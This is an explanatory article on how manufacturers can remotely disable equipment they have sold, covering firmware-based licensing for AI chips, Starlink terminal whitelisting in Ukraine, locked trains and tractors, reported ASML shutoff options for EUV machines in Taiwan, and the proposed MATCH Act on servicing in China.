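# Remote Disabling of Strategic Hardware by Its Makers, and the Distrust It Causes

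## How a seller can disable a machine it has already sold

Remote disabling occurs when someone other than a machine's user stops or degrades it from a distance. For most of industrial history, manufacturers could not do this after selling a machine, and its operator decided whether it ran. Many modern machines contain software that only the maker can change, and the maker can send those changes over a radio or internet link. This usually benefits owners, who get repairs, security fixes and some protection against theft. It also gives the maker, and any government with authority over the maker, some control over equipment in someone else's factory, field or army.

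Disputes about this control tend to center on two terms that people often confuse. A kill switch is a function built into a product that stops it working when it receives a command or lacks a permission. A backdoor is a way into a device that bypasses its normal access controls and that the maker or an intruder has hidden from the user. A kill switch described in the manual is therefore not a backdoor, and some backdoors may be used only for spying.

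Remote disabling matters for artificial intelligence because very few firms make the hardware. Most large AI models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), processors that carry out many calculations in parallel, and Nvidia sells most of them. Factories that make the most advanced chips need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced kind. ASML can reportedly disable those machines remotely, and Chinese regulators have said they suspect Nvidia's chips contain a similar hidden capability. In an emergency involving an AI system, governments might ask such firms to shut down the hardware it runs on.

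### What ties a sold machine to its maker

Firmware, the low-level software that runs inside a chip or device and starts it up, is the part that owners find hardest to free from the maker's control. The maker uses a secret number called a private key to compute a signature for each firmware release, and the device holds a matching public key that can check signatures but cannot produce them. With secure boot, the device checks the signature whenever it powers up and will not start if the check fails. Rollback protection prevents the owner from reinstalling an older release. The device stores the number of the oldest version it may run, and that number can only go up.

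Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, cites Nvidia's product brief to show that the H100, a GPU built for AI work, has both firmware signing and rollback protection. These are ordinary security measures that an owner worried about hackers would want, but they also let whoever holds the signing key decide what the hardware can do. The owner of an H100 cannot write replacement firmware for it, or return to an earlier version once the stored version number has moved past it. Petrie therefore proposes a new restriction that an update could add to chips already sold, with no change to the hardware. He does not report that such a restriction already existed, but he guessed that engineers could build a first working version in three months and a sturdier one in six.

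An owner might decline the update, but Petrie describes other ways a seller or its government could put pressure on the owner. A law could compel the update, the owner could lose favourable treatment when it next applies to buy chips, or the seller could end the warranty.

A modern tractor also stays connected to its maker, reporting its position by GPS and exchanging data. DW, the German broadcaster, reported in 2022 that the software licence of John Deere, the largest maker of farm machinery, does not allow owners or independent mechanics to modify the software. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022) describes a technical restriction as well, called "VIN-locking", which the car industry began and Deere adopted. It allows only an authorised technician with special codes to work on the machine's internal network. A farmer who owns a tractor outright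 may therefore still need the dealer to finish a repair. For more specialised equipment, the maker is also the only source of spare parts and trained engineers.

### Four routes to disabling

A seller can make use of these ties in four ways, which differ most in how quickly they work.

| Route | Speed | Way back | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Fast, if the machine is online | A second command | A sudden stop, often without a stated cause |
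| Permission that expires | When the current permission runs out | A new permission | An expiry date, if the maker shows one |
| Lock triggered by location | At once, but only after someone moves the machine | A code or a visit from the maker | Often a warning plate, then a machine that will not restart |
| Service withdrawal | Months or years | Parts, updates and engineers return | A slow decline |

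To disable machines by direct command, the sender needs a working connection and a way to identify the right ones. Identifying them can be harder than connecting to them, as Ukraine found with Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Starlink has never officially been on sale in Russia, but Russian troops got terminals through third countries, registered to front men. By the end of 2025 the troops were attaching them to drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the lines, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute. Ukrainian units relied on the same service, which ruled out a general blackout.

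The first countermeasure, in place by 31 January 2026, blocked the signal to terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour. The Insider reported that on 2 February the Ukrainian defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a whitelist, and that every unregistered terminal would lose service. Soldiers would register their terminals through a battlefield management system, and civilians through public service centres or a state website. By 5 February, according to The Washington Times (2026), Ukraine said that Russian forces had lost access. The process took about a week, and much of the effort went into telling friendly terminals from hostile ones. SpaceX could disable terminals by cutting off their service, without damaging the hardware.

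An expiring permission disables a machine when a renewal fails to arrive. The seller doesn't have to send a command, so a user cannot escape by unplugging the network cable. Nvidia already sells software that works this way and documents it openly. The software divides a GPU among several virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical computer), each of which needs a licence from a server. According to NVIDIA's *Licensing*, a virtual machine that starts without a licence has full capability for 20 minutes, after which its computing performance drops to an idle level. One that had a licence and then loses contact with the server has seven days by default to reconnect. A valid licence restores full capability immediately, and a standard command shows the user the licence's status and expiry date. An older NVIDIA guide describes a more gradual penalty, with graphics capped at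 15 frames a second after 20 minutes and 3 frames a second after 24 hours. Customers accept these limits as the ordinary enforcement of a software licence.

Researchers have proposed building the same idea into the chip itself, in a scheme called offline licensing. In Petrie's design, a licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a quantity of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. When the chip starts, it checks that the file names the right device, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the regulator signed the file. It then counts down the cycles and halts at zero until someone supplies another file. Petrie's sample licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, roughly a week of work at about 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical rate for such a chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*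 (2025) also allows for the chip to keep running at reduced capacity instead of halting. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the mechanism a "controllable pause button" for hardware already in use.

How fast that button works depends on how much allowance the chip has left when renewals stop, and the hardware limits how small each allowance can be. To stop an owner from using one licence twice, the chip has to record each licence in memory that nobody can rewrite, and Petrie thought existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. Suppose a chip has room for 100 licences and a working life of five years. Each licence must then last about 18 days, so a regulator who stops issuing them could wait nearly that long for the chip to halt. An owner who has saved up unused licences could keep the chip running even longer.

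The best-documented locks triggered by location are on machine tools, the computer-controlled lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. Governments restrict their export because the same machine can make parts for cars or for missiles. Citizen, a Japanese maker, fitted motion detectors to machines bound for other Asian countries in 2001 and to all its new machines from April 2007, according to American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs*. A rival, Mazak, requires a new pass code after every move. All DMG MORI machines carry a GPS-based detector, according to the company's *Export Control*, and staff must register the coordinates of the intended site and the name of the employee who will go there. That employee takes a GPS reading at the site, and the machine unlocks only if the reading matches the registered coordinates, so a machine moved without permission stays locked.

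A lock triggered by movement acts quickly, but it does nothing against a machine that stays where its buyer installed it, and the maker does not choose when it acts. It also cannot distinguish smuggling from an urgent but legitimate move. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) lists evacuation from a natural disaster among the occasions when a user should consult the supplier before moving a machine.

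The slowest route is service withdrawal, in which the seller stops providing the updates, spare parts and engineers that a machine needs. This requires no special function in the product and no connection to it. The machine keeps working until a part wears out or a fault occurs that the owner cannot fix. How long that takes depends on how much upkeep the machine needs and whether someone else can provide it. A farm tractor may last for years if a resourceful mechanic maintains it, but a machine that needs its maker's specialists every few weeks will not last that long. Resuming service is also less certain to restore the machine than supplying a licence or code, because the lack of maintenance may have damaged it.

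### Disclosed functions, undisclosed functions and misused updates

Buyers judge these mechanisms more by whether the seller disclosed them than by what they do. Japanese machine tool makers disclose theirs on the machine itself. JMTBA reproduces the plaque, which states that a relocation detection system will "prohibit machine operation" after a move or a strong vibration and includes a request to call the service office before moving the machine. A customer who dislikes the condition can buy elsewhere. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* reports that Mazak's American president admitted the detectors might make potential customers reluctant.

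For years, Impuls trains built by the Polish company Newag broke down after visits to independent workshops. Lower Silesian Railway lost the use of more than half of its Impuls trains and had to rewrite its timetable. Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system", but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one, according to RAILTARGET. One of the workshops, SPS, hired the security research group Dragon Sector to examine the trains' software. The group found code that locked a train under certain conditions, such as being in GPS areas that covered independent workshops or standing still for more than 21 days. One train, which an independent yard had planned to service in November 2021, locked itself every year on 21 November and 21 December and released itself on the first of the following month.

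Newag denies building the locks. Its spokesman said the source code contained no such function, and the company suggested that competitors had tampered with the trains. It then sued SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement. Woźniak pointed out in *Newag admits* that Newag itself states in the lawsuit that Dragon Sector installed no modified software, which undercuts the suggestion that the researchers planted the locks. Poland's national computer emergency team judged the researchers' conclusions trustworthy. The evidence that the locks existed is therefore strong. Newag has not admitted responsibility, but it has offered no good explanation of how they got there. iFixit, a company that campaigns for the right to repair, reported that three more trains later locked up and that Newag at first refused to release them, then relented.

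An owner may know what is wrong with a machine and still have no lawful way to fix it. Dragon Sector could free most of the trains by changing stored settings, but they left the date-triggered lock in place. Removing it meant altering the software, and an altered train would have needed new safety certification before it could run on public track.

A third worry is that the channel that delivers a product's updates could deliver a harmful one, even if the product has no disabling function. Inspecting the firmware shows what a machine can do now, but the next signed release may change that. The maker need not intend any harm. Petrie notes that a thief could steal the signing key, or an employee could slip a backdoor into an official release. The writer Cory Doctorow argued that Deere's security is so poor that moderately skilled hackers could get hold of its tool for locking tractors. John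 Fulton, an agricultural engineer at Ohio State University, thought that intruders could do serious harm only by breaking into one of the big manufacturers, and that even then they would have to attack farm by farm. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* quotes both men, but neither pointed to an actual attack of this kind.

The owner of a disabled machine may be unable to tell sabotage from malfunction. In late 2025 hundreds of Porsches across Russia would not start after their factory-fitted alarm modules lost their satellite link. Porsche had suspended its business in the country in 2022, and a representative of Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, said that someone might have disabled the cars deliberately. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) notes that no evidence had emerged for this. Some owners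 got their cars started by disconnecting the battery for up to ten hours, which is at least as consistent with a fault as with sabotage. The suspicion arose because the cars contained a module that could stop the engine and Porsche had political reasons for suspending its business in Russia.

### The farm machines from Melitopol

The most widely told story of remote disabling in wartime comes from Melitopol, a city in southern Ukraine that Russian forces occupied in early March 2022. Nearly every version goes back to one CNN report, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (Fylyppov and Lister, 1 May 2022), which relies mainly on one local contact whom CNN did not name for safety reasons.

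According to the contact, Russian troops first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership. Over the following weeks they took everything else, 27 machines in all, worth nearly $5 million and including combines worth $300,000 each. Some went to a nearby village. Others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia, and their GPS units allowed them to be tracked as far as the village of Zakhan Yurt. There, the contact said, the new owners found that they could not turn the harvesters on, because someone had locked them remotely.

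The number of stolen machines is therefore fairly clear, but we don't know how many were disabled. The contact spoke only of the harvesters taken to Chechnya, not of all 27 machines, and Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, wrote that "some of the equipment" had stopped working. CNN's account has a little outside support. DW found that Väderstad, a Swedish company whose machines were also stolen, had commented under Agrotek's Facebook posts about the thefts that the machines had been locked remotely.

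Nobody has established who sent the command. CNN did not say, as the motoring site The Drive noted at the time, and later accounts differ. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credited the dealership, while Entrepreneur's *John Deere Remotely Disables Tractors Stolen in Ukraine by Russian Troops* credited the manufacturer. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* first credits "unidentified Ukrainians" and later names the dealership. If a dealer with eight stores could lock the machines without help, then Deere has given this power to many local businesses. If the order came from Deere, then an American company disabled equipment held by an occupying army in a war zone.

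The lock kept the thieves from using the harvesters, at least for a time, but it did not return the machines to Agrotek or make them worthless. When CNN published its report, the harvesters were at a farm near Grozny, the Chechen capital. The contact expected that the thieves could still make money by selling the machines for parts, and believed they had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock. The attempt had some chance of success, since American farmers who wanted to repair their own tractors had been buying cracked copies of John Deere's software from Ukraine for years before the invasion.

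## ASML's most advanced machines in Taiwan

Officials have considered what would happen to ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The machines cost more than €200 million each. Their biggest buyer is TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes chips designed by other firms, including Nvidia and Apple. About 90% of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan. If China captured the factories intact, it would gain machines that ASML says it has never shipped there.

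### What Bloomberg reported in May 2024

The claim that ASML could disable these machines remotely comes from a Bloomberg article, *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan*, published on 21 May 2024. Its reporters relied on at least four unnamed sources. Two said that US officials had privately told Dutch and Taiwanese officials that they worried about a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Two others said that the Dutch government had met ASML to discuss the threat, and that the company had reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. They added that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks.

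The report has little technical detail. In the full text, which TechCentral reprinted, the sources said that an EUV machine needs regular servicing and updates, and that ASML can force a shutoff as part of that work, which "would act as a kill switch". They also said that the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. The reporters did not say who employed their sources or whether anyone had ever tried the shutoff. They wrote that TSMC also has a way to disable the machines, but did not describe it.

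Nobody confirmed this on the record. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments did not reply. If the sources were right, ASML told the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely. That statement is good evidence, but ASML had a reason to sound reassuring because the Dutch government licenses its exports.

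Later versions of the story were often more certain than the original. The Bangkok Post opened its edited copy with "Plans are in place", and the trade site Evertiq used the headline "ASML: we can disable our machines remotely", as if the company had said so publicly. Asia Business Daily's *ASML to Remotely Halt Semiconductor Equipment if China Invades Taiwan* said both companies "have announced" the capability. Aliyeva (2024) wrote in *Dutch company can remotely shut down machines in Taiwan* that ASML had given its assurance to Washington, although Bloomberg's sources had described a meeting with the Dutch government. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024), however, reported that ASML had again declined to comment and concluded that it was uncertain whether the company had this power.

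Two days after the report, a lawmaker asked Taiwan's new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about it, and his answer was the closest thing to official confirmation. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024) quotes him as saying, "It can be done." But he was talking about internet-connected machinery in any industry, and he did not claim to know what ASML had built into its products.

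### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine uses light to draw lines on a wafer's light-sensitive coating, and light of a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. The best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), while EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres.

To produce this light, the machine sends about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a chamber and fires a powerful laser at each one. The tin turns into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons, and the plasma gives off EUV light. A large curved mirror called the collector gathers the light and directs it into the rest of the machine.

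Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to send the beam through a near-vacuum and focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum and reflects about 70% of the light that reaches it. After ten reflections, less than 3% of the light is left (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). If dirt lowered each mirror's reflectivity from 70% to 65%, the wafer would receive only about half as much light.

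The beam also bounces off the mask, which carries the pattern for a single layer of the chip. Further mirrors shrink the pattern onto the wafer, which moves underneath on a fast, precise stage. A chip has many layers, and the software has to line up each new one with those already printed.

*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes tolerances that are often smaller than an atom, across thousands of interdependent processes. A slight change in temperature, vibration or alignment lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. An EUV machine can therefore become useless to a chipmaker while still running.

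The machine also wears out its own parts. Tin from the plasma settles on the collector, a mirror that Silicon Canals reports engineers have to replace roughly once a year. Installing a new machine takes months and requires ASML's engineers on site. TSMC does some of the routine maintenance under a joint service contract, which gives its staff access to the machines' systems. TSMC still depends on ASML for spare parts.

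### The June 2026 dispute over a machine in China

The best public evidence of how closely ASML watches its machines comes from an accusation made two years after Bloomberg's earlier report. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings in 2026 that he was concerned one of their EUV machines had reached China, according to a Bloomberg report of 19 June. ASML replied the same day that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). It also called the rumours "inaccurate and damaging to our reputation" (Shilov, 2026, *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*).

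US officials have shown no evidence for the accusation. Several said anonymously that ASML had sent Chinese customers specialised transport equipment and other components for use with EUV machines, which ASML denies. They refused to provide records, saying the information was sensitive, and did not say they had proof of a complete machine in China. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, they also would not explain why they had taken no public enforcement action over such a serious suspected breach. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) notes that Washington had raised similar suspicions before without producing evidence.

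Many people outside the US government doubted the story. In *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, Liu (2026) reported from Beijing that some industry observers ridiculed it because an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs extensive installation, calibration and service. In *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Hoogeveen (2026), a member of the Dutch parliament, asked the government whether Washington had shared any concrete information with it. The Dutch foreign ministry had already said that it enforced its export rules very strictly. At the end of July, Gilli and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet published supporting evidence.

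ASML argued that none of its EUV machines were in China by describing how it tracks them. After a meeting with Lutnick in April, it circulated a document in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". TechSpot reports that the document lists 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned, with none in China. According to the document, ASML can automatically detect any interruption, abnormal behaviour or loss of connectivity across the fleet, and customers cannot move a machine without its help because moving one requires special handling. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had given a reporter a similar account about six weeks before the story broke. Loizos (2026), in *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*, recalls him saying that every machine ASML had shipped was either in use with a monitored customer or had come back in pieces. He also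 said that an internal barrier kept the company's staff in China away from EUV technology, documents and training.

If this account is accurate, ASML keeps a complete inventory and has a working data connection to the machines in use. Both methods have limits, however. ASML can see that a machine has lost its connection, but not where the machine is. A decommissioned machine sends no signal, so ASML has to rely on its records of returned machines. The account also comes entirely from ASML, which had a lot to lose. It expected about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and Congress was considering a bill that would stop much of that trade.

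ASML was much more open about monitoring in 2026 than it had been about shutoffs in 2024. The document, as TechSpot describes it, includes no claim that ASML could disable a stray machine, though this doesn't show that it can't. A smuggler would presumably have disconnected the machine, so a shutoff that needs a connection would be of little use.

### Which routes could stop the machines, and how fast

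ASML could plausibly stop the machines with a direct command, since they have a connection to the company and software controls everything they do. But a machine can send data about its condition without accepting commands, and no public document shows that EUV machines accept a stop command from outside the factory. Even if they do, an occupier could disconnect the machines before the command arrived, or fighting might cut Taiwan's links with the outside world first.

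The 2024 sources connected the shutoff with servicing and updates, and TNW took this to mean that ASML would deliver it in a software update. In that case someone might have to install the update, perhaps an engineer inside a factory under attack. TSMC's staff could also disable the machines without a special function, since they already have access to the systems. A technician could probably ruin a machine quickly by hand because the tolerances are so tight.

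The other two technical routes have less support. Nobody has reported that EUV machines need a permission that expires. A lock triggered by location would not help, because an invader would want to use the machines where they stand. ASML says that customers cannot move a machine on their own because it is difficult to handle, and does not mention a lock.

Withdrawing service would be the surest way to disable the machines. War might end service without anyone deciding to, since parts would stop arriving and foreign engineers would leave. Evertiq argued in 2024 that ASML might not need to use its shutoff because the specialists were unlikely to stay in Taiwan during an invasion.

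Bloomberg's sources said the machines would stop "quickly" but gave no figure. The collector mirror allows a rough estimate. If each machine needs a new mirror every year and the replacement dates are spread evenly, about a twelfth of the fleet would need one within a month of the supply ending, and half within six months. Other parts might fail sooner, and yields would probably fall before the machines stopped, but an occupier could use up TSMC's spare parts and then take apart some machines to keep others going. The fleet would probably decline over weeks and months, while a direct command, if it exists and arrives in time, could stop it on the first day.

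An occupier would also start from a better position than a smuggler. Gilli and colleagues argue that getting an EUV machine or its components into China would not bring the experience, supplier relationships and maintenance skills needed to run it competitively. In Taiwan, an invader would find whole factories already installed and calibrated. If any of TSMC's engineers had stayed, it might persuade or force some of them to work. They know the routine maintenance well, though they could not make ASML's parts.

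### Whether useless factories would deter an invasion

The deterrence argument is that China would have less reason to invade Taiwan if it knew that the chip factories would not work afterwards. Those factories are very valuable. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, said in May 2024 that the company made 99% of the world's AI accelerators, which include Nvidia's GPUs.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that a military invasion would leave its factory "non-operable". Bloomberg's report, printed in the Taipei Times (2024), presents these remarks as a hint that an invader would find the machines out of order. Liu's words fit a remote shutoff, but they fit a factory that had run out of foreign parts and support equally well.

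*Broken Nest*, a 2021 article by the political scientists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, proposed a more drastic measure: the United States and Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. The aim was to make Taiwan costly to hold as well as unattractive to seize. A remote shutoff would serve a similar purpose without explosives, and might be reversible.

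The argument is weaker if chips are not the reason for an invasion. China claimed Taiwan for decades before EUV machines existed, and its president, Xi Jinping, has refused to rule out force. Losing the island's chip factories would probably not deter a government that wants Taiwan for reasons of sovereignty. It might even see an advantage in the loss, because American chip designers such as Nvidia would lose their main source of advanced chips, while Chinese chipmakers already work without EUV machines. The Chinese firm SMIC has made seven-nanometre chips with DUV machines by printing several patterns on the same wafer. Gilli and colleagues call this method inefficient and hard to scale, but it would still be available if TSMC's factories stopped.

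Even if a shutoff deterred no one, it could still be worth having because it would keep an occupier from using the machines. According to Bloomberg's sources, the worries US officials raised in private were about what would happen in an attack. How long this would matter depends partly on China's progress in building its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in China. If China eventually makes such machines in quantity, capturing TSMC's would be worth less, and so would the power to disable them.

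China may also not believe the threat. Somebody would have to decide when to stop the machines, and neither ASML nor any government has publicly said who that would be. Stopping them early would cripple Taiwan's most valuable industry in a war Taiwan might still win, but waiting could give the occupier time to cut the connection. ASML would also be disabling equipment owned by TSMC, its largest EUV customer, possibly against TSMC's wishes. The threat of service withdrawal is easier to believe because nobody has to make this choice under pressure, and an invader can expect the parts to stop coming whatever ASML and TSMC decide.

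Gina Raimondo, US commerce secretary in 2024, said that a Chinese takeover of TSMC would be "absolutely devastating", TNW reported. Buyers would lose most of the same chips if TSMC's own side disabled the factories. China would know that a threat so harmful to the people making it is hard to carry out.

A reversible shutoff reduces the problem, since the factories could restart after a failed invasion. But an occupier could offer to resume chip exports if ASML restored the machines, and buyers everywhere, short of chips, would have reason to want the deal. Demolition would rule out such a deal, but the world would then have to replace machines that take months just to install. Machines left idle through a war would probably need a lot of work too, so even a reversible shutoff could lead to a long shortage.

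### Why TSMC did not protest

TSMC declined to comment on the 2024 report that ASML could switch off TSMC's most important machines, and the two companies have continued to work together. One likely reason is that the reported shutoff was aimed at an invader and would be used only after TSMC had lost control of its factories. Bloomberg reported that TSMC could disable the machines too, so the company may have seen the shutoff as partly under its own control. Liu had also told CNN that the factories would be useless to anyone who took them by force, and the report made this more believable.

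The news also changed TSMC's position very little. Its machines already could not run for long without parts from ASML, so ASML could eventually have stopped them by withholding parts, even without a kill switch. TSMC could not have bought EUV machines from anyone else. A public complaint would have drawn attention to this dependence but not reduced it.

In September 2026, ASML and TSMC announced a joint effort to move High NA EUV, the newest and most precise version of the technology, from six-inch masks to twelve-inch ones. Their *艾司摩爾與台積公司引領產業轉移升級至大尺寸High NA EUV光罩* (2026) sets a target of 2031 for a pilot line and 2033 for machines ready for mass production. This long commitment is only weak evidence that TSMC trusts ASML. A chipmaker that distrusted its supplier would probably avoid such a commitment if it had an alternative, but TSMC has none.

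## ASML's servicing of machines in China

Chinese chipmakers also depend on ASML, but for older DUV machines, which other companies can make too. ASML's engineers still maintain the machines it has sold in China. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop this maintenance, which would amount to service withdrawal, the slowest way to disable a machine.

The bill's sponsors regard ASML's servicing of machines in China as a gap in export controls. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, argued in November 2026 that if the servicing stopped, Chinese factories would keep operating and ASML would lose its control over the machines.

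### What ASML's engineers do

The bill mainly targets immersion DUV machines, the most precise of the older type. They keep a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which lets the lens focus a wider cone of light. The narrowest line a lithography machine can print is roughly k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) measures the width of that cone, and k₁ depends on the chipmaker's process. At a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a k₁ of 0.28, the water raises NA from about 0.93 to 1.35 and narrows the line from 58 nanometres to 40.

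To print features finer than a single exposure allows, a chipmaker has to expose the same layer several times, as SMIC did for its seven-nanometre chips. Each exposure has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. This alignment is called overlay. Lenses warm up, stages wear and sensors age, so a machine's overlay gradually worsens without recalibration, even if nothing has broken.

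Servicing includes much more than repair. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) defines it to cover both in-person and remote work, including installation, calibration, diagnosis, software and firmware updates, training and "process adjustments". Some of this work is advice on getting more working chips from each wafer. ASML (2026) has described using AI to diagnose faults faster and shorten service time. A company that maintains machines worldwide can learn from the faults in all of them, while a local repair firm sees only the machines it works on.

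### What the rules allow, and what the bill would add

The Netherlands bans exports of EUV machines to China and restricts exports of the more advanced immersion DUV machines, according to TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review*. American toolmakers such as KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the Dutch and Japanese governments still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, even for machines they could no longer sell there. Washington has pressed the Dutch government to change its policy since at least 2024. Dick Schoof, then prime minister, responded that he would weigh ASML's interests against the American request, according to van Gerven's *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as "economically motivated"* (2024).

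| Activity in China | Rules in late 2026 | House bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Selling EUV machines | Banned | Banned |
| Selling immersion DUV machines | Restricted for the more advanced models | Licence needed for every model, normally refused |
| American firms servicing advanced factories | Banned | Banned |
| ASML servicing Chinese-owned advanced factories | Allowed | Licence needed, normally refused |
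| ASML servicing existing foreign-owned factories | Allowed | Generally exempt |

Members of both parties introduced the bill, formally the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, in early April 2026. It would give allied countries that make chip equipment 150 days to adopt controls as strict as the American ones. If any did not, US agencies would have to "require a license for all servicing of any applicable item" in a covered facility and follow a policy of denial, which means refusing nearly every application. The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. The law would expire after five years.

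The definitions are very broad. A covered facility is any Chinese-owned factory in China that makes advanced chips, or any facility that belongs, or has ever belonged, to certain companies. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, lists SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, so even an old SMIC plant that makes simple chips for cars would count. Practically every ASML machine would be an applicable item, because the term can include any foreign product that has any controlled American content or contains a chip that US officials presume was made with American technology.

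The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) on 22 April, and senators introduced a companion bill, S. 4281. In July, sources told reporters that senior senators would add the act to the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), on Senator Jim Banks's website. The act had not become law by early December 2026, and Congress could change its servicing clause before passing it.

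The Dutch government has rejected the bill, telling POLITICO that the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). If the bill passed, the United States would order a Dutch company to stop servicing machines that Chinese companies own, against the wishes of the Dutch government. A chipmaker deciding whether to rely on ASML therefore has to consider American politics as well as ASML's own intentions.

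### Fouquet's argument that service is control

Fouquet made his case in November at an event held by the American news outlet Semafor, alongside Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026) gives his remarks in Chinese translation. Fouquet said that a maker knows the true condition of a machine after delivery only if it does the maintenance. He promised that if ASML left its Chinese customers' factories, someone would immediately start servicing the machines under another brand. He said this had already happened to some of ASML's peers, and the factories using their machines were still running normally.

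On export controls more broadly, he said that a government should avoid releasing a technology too quickly, but that refusing it altogether pushes customers to develop their own. According to a 快科技 report of 21 November, he compared a total ban to leaving people in a desert, where they will plant a garden sooner if their food is cut off. In an interview a few days later, he said that ASML had held close to 100% of China's lithography market for nearly 30 years. He argued that ASML could keep both the technological gap and the business by selling China equipment more than a decade behind the frontier, according to 快科技's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026).

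In earlier remarks that TrendForce reported, Fouquet also said ASML wanted to keep servicing its machines in China because Chinese companies might leak sensitive information if they maintained the machines alone. ASML's engineers can watch over the company's secrets while they are on site. If they leave, Chinese technicians will have to take the machines apart to keep them running, and will learn how they work.

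His two main claims are in some tension, because if ASML's departure would not stop the machines, it is hard to see what control servicing provides. The best reading is that servicing gives ASML information and leaves the customer little reason to train its own repair staff. ASML could use that dependence to pressure a customer by threatening to leave, but would lose most of that leverage if it left. 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水：就算撤走DUV工程师，中国晶圆厂照样转* (2026) adds that any ability China developed to maintain the machines would outlast a change of policy. The bill's ban would lapse after five years, but Chinese technicians would keep the skills they had learned.

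Fouquet's general warning about bans is harder to reconcile with his view of EUV. TrendForce reports that he said the EUV ban works and would leave China's chip industry 10 to 15 years behind. A ban can evidently hold a country back for a long time if the country has no other supplier and no machine to copy. But Chinese factories already have many DUV machines and people who have run them for years.

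### The case for cutting off service

The sponsors justify the servicing clause partly on grounds of fairness. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes closing "servicing" loopholes and levelling the playing field for American firms, which are already barred from this work. ChinaTalk calls the clause the critical part of the bill because a ban on new sales does not affect machines already installed.

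The technical argument is that an unserviced machine makes fewer good chips long before it stops, because a wafer goes through many exposures and small errors add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each exposure succeeds on 99.5% of chips and that worse maintenance lowers this to 99%. The yield would fall from about 95% to 90% for a simple chip that needs 10 such exposures, and from about 82% to 67% for an advanced chip that needs 40. A cut-off in servicing would therefore do the most damage to advanced chips made by repeated DUV exposure, including China's own AI processors. Liu similarly argued that Chinese chipmakers can make only limited progress with older equipment if access to DUV tightens.

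Fouquet's reply only partly answers this. He said factories that had lost their suppliers' service were still running normally, but a factory could run every day and still lose a large part of its most valuable output. He did not give the factories' yields or say which chips they were making.

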